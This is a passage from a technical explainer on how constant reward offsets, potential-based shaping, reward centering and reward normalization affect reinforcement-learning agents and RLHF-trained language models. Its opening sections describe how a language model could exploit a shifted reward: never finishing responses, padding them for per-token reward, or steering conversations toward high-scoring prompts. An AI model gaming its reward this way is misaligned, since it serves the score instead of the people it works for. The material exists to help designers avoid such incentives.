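Discounting by token would break the first condition. Suppose a 100-token response has a score of 2 and a 400-token response has a score of 2.5. With γ = 0.999, the discounted scores are 1.81 and 1.68, so the short response is better. If a developer subtracts 3 from both original scores, the discounted scores become −0.91 and −0.34, and the long response is better.

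The second condition fails if the program gives a reward of 0 to responses that it cuts off at a length limit. When most finished responses have negative scores, the language model gets more reward by never finishing. Raising the scores of all finished responses removes that incentive without changing their ranking.

### A constant for every token or turn

A constant reward for each token favors longer responses if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. In the undiscounted example, the long response leads by 0.5 and has 300 more tokens, so the two tie at a penalty of 0.5/300, or about 0.0017 per token. With a larger penalty, the short response is better. At +0.01 per token, a rambling 1,000-token response with a score of 0.5 is worth 10.5, while the good 400-token response is worth 6.5.

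Such a constant can also come from the comparisons themselves. If a program learns a reward for each token and adds them up, comparisons between responses of different lengths do determine the offset. If the people making the comparisons generally prefer longer responses, the program would learn a positive reward per token, and the language model could increase its total reward by writing more.

If a developer adds up the scores for each response in a conversation, each score becomes a reward per turn. Suppose one assistant solves a problem in two turns with scores of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, while another takes six turns and scores 2 each time, for a total of 12. The slower assistant looks better. Subtracting 3 from every score changes the totals to 1 and −6, so the faster assistant looks better. Both sets of scores fit the original comparisons equally well, because people compared responses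 to the same prompt.

Those comparisons leave more than a single offset undetermined, because the reward model could add a different constant to its scores for each prompt without changing its predictions. These constants don't matter when each response counts separately. If the scores are added across turns, however, the assistant can raise its total by steering the conversation toward prompts with high constants.

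Developers may also add a penalty per turn on purpose, so that an agent working with software tools doesn't waste steps. As with the delivery robot, the largest safe penalty depends on how often the agent already succeeds. Suppose solving a task is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and the agent can give up after one turn. If an early version succeeds 20% of the time and takes 30 turns on average, trying earns more than giving up only if the penalty is below 0.2/29, or about 0.007 per turn. For a version that succeeds 80% of the time and takes 15 turns, the limit is 0.8/14, or about 0.057.

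## Shifting rewards without changing the task

Most of the offsets described so far were accidents, but designers may also shift rewards on purpose, because programs learn faster when the values they estimate are close to zero. In a task that ends, designers can do this without changing the best policy by adding a different amount on the last step of each episode than on the other steps.

### Why a large offset slows learning

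In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding an offset c to every reward doesn't change the best policy, but it adds c/(1 − γ) to every value the agent has to learn. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a loop of three states, from A to B to C and back to A. It receives 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other two moves, so its average reward is 1 per step.

| | A | B | C |
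|---|---|---|---|
| Values, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Values, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Values after subtracting 1 from every reward, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Values after subtracting 1 from every reward, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the values of all three states share a component of about 100 and differ by only about 2. An agent chooses between actions by comparing values, so only the differences affect its choice. A program that stores its estimates in a table has to raise each entry to around 100 separately. A neural network whose estimates are off by 3% may not identify the best state.

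*Reward centering* subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. The simplest version keeps a running average of the rewards the agent receives. This works if the agent is learning about the policy it follows, but many algorithms learn about one policy while following another. In one test, the policy of interest had an average reward of 0.25, while the running average settled at about 0.5 because the agent was following a more rewarding policy. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 changes the offset in every value from 25 to −25. Naik and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which adjusts the average using the same prediction errors that adjust the values.

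The main test in "Reward Centering" was a queue of jobs waiting for a set of servers. The agent receives 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority, and 0 for rejecting it. At γ = 0.999, the values Q-learning had learned by the end of training were around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Performance got worse as γ approached 1 only when rewards weren't centered.

The researchers then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue. All five versions have the same best policy, but standard Q-learning behaved very differently on them. With centering, it behaved much the same on all five. In another task, where the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit, standard Q-learning did well even at high discount factors because the original rewards happened to be at a convenient level. It no longer did well once the researchers shifted the rewards.

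### The same test on larger tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested reward centering on six Atari games and 15 tasks with simulated robots. They made these tasks continuing by removing the time limits. When a robot fell and had to be reset, the rewards after the reset still counted.

Across four widely used algorithms, adding 100 to every reward in the robot tasks worsened the average result in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. In about a dozen, the trained agent did worse than one that acted at random. Centering completely removed this harm.

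Centering also helped with the original rewards, but unevenly. The SAC algorithm improved by 158% on average across the robot tasks. Nearly all of that came from a swimming robot task, where it improved by 2,273%. The average improvement on the other 14 tasks was about 7%. Performance still fell when the discount factor γ was close to 1, though less sharply than without centering.

These results don't apply to tasks that end. Naik and colleagues warn that centering can change such a task. In their example, an agent in a grid receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good.

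Converting the task into a continuing one makes centering safe, but it can also change the best policy. Wan and colleagues trained walking robots on both versions of their tasks, then ran all of them for 10,000 steps in the continuing version, where each reset carried a penalty of 10. With SAC, a humanoid robot trained on the continuing version needed about 164 resets, compared with 1.4 for one trained on the episodic version. The robot trained on the continuing version still collected more reward per step, 8.0 against 6.2. When it fell in training, it took a penalty of only 10 and started again, whereas a robot that fell in the episodic version lost all future rewards. A designer who wants a robot that rarely falls would probably prefer the one trained on the episodic version.

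### A constant shift that keeps the ranking

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward, where Φ(state) is called the state's *potential*. Over a whole episode, almost all of these additions cancel. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Grześ gives the general formula for an episode of T steps:

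new return = old return + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best. But the agent influences where and when the episode ends, so the potential of the last state can change which policy is best. The last state's term is zero if Φ is zero in every state where an episode ends.

To get a constant shift, we set Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state before the end and to 0 in the absorbing state. The additions are then:

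- **On an ordinary step:** −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c
- **On the step that ends the episode:** 0 + c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

The safe way to shift rewards is to add c on every ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) on the last one. Every return then rises by exactly c/(1 − γ), whether the episode lasts one step or forever. When c is positive, the larger addition on the last step cancels the penalty that a constant offset would put on ending the episode.

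We can check this in the corridor with γ = 0.9, r = 0 and a shift of +2. With a plain offset, standing still is worth 20 and walking to the goal only 15.3. With the correction, the last step receives an extra 20 instead of 2. The agent walking to the goal gets 2 on each of the first five steps, worth 8.2 in total, and 30 on the sixth, worth 17.7 after discounting. Walking is then worth 25.9 and standing still 20, which restores the original gap of 5.9.

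Three details of the program can spoil the correction:

- **The type of ending.** The larger payment applies to every termination, including failures such as the pit. If the program bootstraps at a time limit, the cut-off counts as an ordinary step and gets only c.
- **The discount factor.** The correction has to use the same γ as the learning algorithm. Suppose someone raises γ to 0.99 but leaves the last payment at 20. Walking to the goal is then worth 38 and standing still 200, so the agent stalls again.
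- **Limits on the size of rewards.** If the program caps rewards at 10, it cuts most of the last payment. In that case the designer can give the terminal state a value of c/(1 − γ) instead, and add only c on the last step.

### Whether any other shift would work

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that potential-based shaping always preserves the best policy, and that no other addition to the rewards is guaranteed to do so without knowledge of the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the second result to designers who have certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions between states.

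This is consistent with the fact that a constant offset is harmless when all episodes have the same length. Later researchers generalized shaping to potentials that also depend on the time step, and the harmless offset is an example. With γ = 1, let Φ be −c times the number of steps left. Each step reduces that number by one, so Φ rises by c and the agent receives an extra reward of c. At the end no steps are left, so Φ is zero, as shaping requires. If the agent can end the episode early, it may stop with steps left, when Φ is not zero.

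Grześ gives an example of the damage a nonzero final potential can do. An agent can choose between two exits:

| Exit | True reward | Potential | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The second exit is better under the true rewards, which are 0 for the first exit and 100 for the second. Shaping makes the first exit look better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Shaping also subtracts the current state's potential from both rewards, but that potential is 0 here. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the true rewards.

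Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step instead. This doesn't work, because the states just before the exits could have the misleading potentials. Suppose the state before the first exit has a potential of 1,000 and the state before the second has a potential of 10. The agent collects 1,000γ for entering the state before the first exit, and no later step cancels that gain. With a final potential of zero, the last step to the first exit gives −1,000, which cancels it.

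Designers often guide an agent with potentials, for example by giving states near the goal a higher Φ. The last step then usually subtracts the extra reward the agent collected along the way, which can look like a bug. Removing this deduction may change the best policy.

### Why the correction fails without discounting

With γ = 1, the terminal reward of c/(1 − γ) would be infinite, and any fixed finite reward would change the return of every finished episode by the same amount. In the corridor, an offset of 2 raises the return for reaching the goal by 10 more than the return for reaching the pit. To cancel this difference, the terminal reward would have to be −2 for every step taken. This would subtract the whole offset at the end of the episode, but an agent that stood still forever would never have it subtracted.

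The formula for shaping leads to the same conclusion. If Φ is constant and γ = 1, every step adds Φ − Φ = 0 except the last, which adds −Φ. Shaping therefore allows a constant shift only as a single reward at the end of the episode.

Adding a constant to the reward on the last step can bring the values closer to zero. In the corridor with r = −1 and γ = 1, the values of the six ordinary squares run from 4 to 9. Subtracting 6.5 from the last reward shifts them to between −2.5 and 2.5 without changing any decision.

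For the undiscounted case, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* assumes that every policy is proper, meaning that it eventually ends the episode with probability 1. Otherwise the agent may avoid a deduction on the last step by never finishing, like the chess program that shuffles its pieces forever. In the corridor with r = −1, the agent can't gain by doing this, because standing still forever has a return of minus infinity.

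### Shifting rewards or shifting the first estimates

A corrected shift doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how the agent explores. Wiewiora (2003) explains how in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards based on Φ. The other receives the original rewards, but its starting estimate for every action is higher by the state's potential. Wiewiora proves that both agents change their estimates by the same amount after every step.

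For a corrected shift of c, the potential is −c/(1 − γ), so adding c to the rewards has the same effect as lowering all the starting estimates by c/(1 − γ). We can check this for the corridor with γ = 0.9, a shift of +2, and agents that replace the old estimate completely after each step:

| Experience | Shifted rewards, estimates start at 0 | Original rewards, estimates start at −20 |
|---|---|---|
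| Standing still | 0 becomes 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | −20 becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−20) = −18 |
| Entering the goal | 0 becomes 10 + 20 = 30 | −20 becomes 10 |

For both agents, the estimate rises by 2 in the first row and by 30 in the second. Without the correction, the first agent's estimate for entering the goal would rise by only 12, and the two agents' estimates would no longer match. The equivalence also requires the terminal state's value to stay at zero in both programs.

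In any state, the two agents' estimates differ by the same amount for every action. The agents therefore choose in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. This is true of agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, agents that sometimes act at random instead, and agents that choose actions with probabilities based on these differences.

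A positive shift is therefore like starting with low estimates, which discourages exploration, and a negative shift is like starting with high ones, which encourages it. This probably explains much of the difference between Naik and colleagues' results with 8 added to the queue's rewards and with 8 subtracted.

Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose program stores its estimates in a table should change the starting estimates instead of the rewards. This is harder with a neural network because the designer can't set each state's estimate directly. Shifting the rewards may still be useful in that case, but the designer should check whether the shift encourages or discourages exploration.

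### Learning the shift during training

The designer usually doesn't know in advance which shift would bring the values closest to zero, so De Asis and colleagues have the program learn it. The program subtracts a single number, b, from every reward. It also gives the terminal state a value of −b/(1 − γ) instead of zero, which applies the correction for the last step. After each step, it uses its prediction error to adjust both the value estimate and b.

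The proof for shaping with a fixed potential doesn't directly apply here, because b changes during training. The researchers show that their method is equivalent to adding one shared number to all the value estimates and learning it with them. They prove that the estimates converge when the program evaluates a fixed policy with a *linear* model, which calculates each value as a weighted sum of features of the state. This convergence proof also covers undiscounted episodes, with b subtracted only on the last step. It doesn't cover neural networks or changing policies, which most of the experiments use.

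The first experiment used a 10×10 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, an agent that learned b completed episodes at a much higher rate than one using standard Q-learning. With a reward of 0 per step and +1 at the goal, learning b made little difference. De Asis and colleagues had predicted this, because values vary more across the grid with the step penalty. Along the shortest route, they range from −8.5 to −1 with the step penalty and from 0.17 to 1 with the goal reward.

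This explanation doesn't quite fit an agent that stores its estimates in a table. Multiplying all rewards by 9 wouldn't change that agent's behavior, because its estimates start at 0 and would all become 9 times as large. The goal reward would then be 9, and a corrected shift of −1 would make the reward −1 on every step, including the last, where it becomes 9 − 10. By Wiewiora's result, that shift only changes where the estimates start. They start above all the true values with the step penalty and below them with the goal reward. This difference is a better explanation than the spread of the values. It also fits the researchers' observation that both methods did worse with the goal reward, possibly because the agent had trouble finding the goal.

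The other experiments used neural networks in a *streaming* setting, where the program learns from each step once and doesn't store it. Most ran for 30 repetitions:

| Tasks | Effect of learning the shift |
|---|---|
| Five small Atari-like games (MinAtar) | better in four, about equal in Breakout |
| Five simulated robots (MuJoCo) | much better for Ant and HalfCheetah, no worse for Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d |
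| A robot arm with −1 per step until it reaches a target | much better, with both a large and a small target |

Ant and HalfCheetah also had the largest returns, so a shift could remove more. The researchers compared their method with PopArt, an older technique that centers and rescales the network's output. PopArt was less consistent in the games and did not significantly improve results for the MuJoCo robots.

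The method adds a setting, η, which determines how fast b changes relative to the other estimates. In the neural-network experiments, the researchers tried six values of η from 0.01 to 1,000 and reported results for the best one. This favors their method somewhat, since the standard version had no such setting to tune. They also point out that setting η to 0 gives the standard version, so a well-tuned η should never do worse. The results are good evidence that centering can help in tasks that end, but they don't show how well it works with a value of η chosen in advance.

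### Normalizing rewards in software

Many training programs *normalize* rewards, which means adjusting them automatically to a convenient size. In statistics, normalizing usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For rewards in a task that can end, **dividing by a positive number is safe, but subtracting the mean is not**, because that applies an offset. (The experiments with human comparisons in 2017 did subtract the mean, but in tasks the agent couldn't end.)

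The common libraries follow this rule by scaling rewards without subtracting the mean. Gymnasium's NormalizeReward divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. The description at the top of the file misleadingly mentions normalizing rewards "to a mean and standard deviation", but according to a comment in the code, the program doesn't subtract the mean. Stable-Baselines3, a library of training algorithms, subtracts the mean from the agent's observations and divides them by their standard deviation, but it only divides the rewards. The code for lagom, a smaller library, includes a warning in capitals not to subtract the mean.

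A programmer explained the reason in *Gamma in VecNormalize for rms updates*, a 2018 GitHub discussion of similar code. If every reward is 1, the agent earns more by staying alive longer, but subtracting the mean makes every reward 0 and removes that incentive. The programmer also explained why the scale comes from discounted sums instead of single rewards. A reward of 10 on every step isn't very large, but with γ = 0.99 it produces returns of around 1,000, and neural networks learn poorly from such large numbers.

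The scale changes during training as the program collects more data, so early and late rewards in the same episode can be scaled slightly differently. This matters most at the start of training. Gymnasium's documentation warns that the scaling will be wrong for a while after the tool starts or the policy changes. But a changing scale can't make a positive reward negative, so it can't turn a survival bonus into a reason to end the episode.

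The cap that often follows the division is more dangerous. By default, Stable-Baselines3 limits each scaled reward to between −10 and 10. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step and a further 99 for failing, which is just enough to rule out deliberate failure at γ = 0.99. Dividing by 5 makes an ordinary step worth −0.2 and should make the failing step worth −20, the same as an endless run of ordinary steps. The cap raises the failing step to −10, so the agent now does better by failing at once. A designer who uses large exit rewards should raise the cap or check how often the program applies it.

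Subtracting a mean from the return, rather than from each reward, may be harmless. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected in that state. They subtract the expected return, called a *baseline*, from the actual one. Naik and colleagues describe this as perhaps the closest thing to reward centering in episodic tasks. The baseline is the same for every action in a state, so unlike a reward offset, it doesn't favor longer or shorter episodes. A designer can tell the two apart in unfamiliar code by checking whether the program subtracts the mean from each reward before summing them or from the return afterwards.
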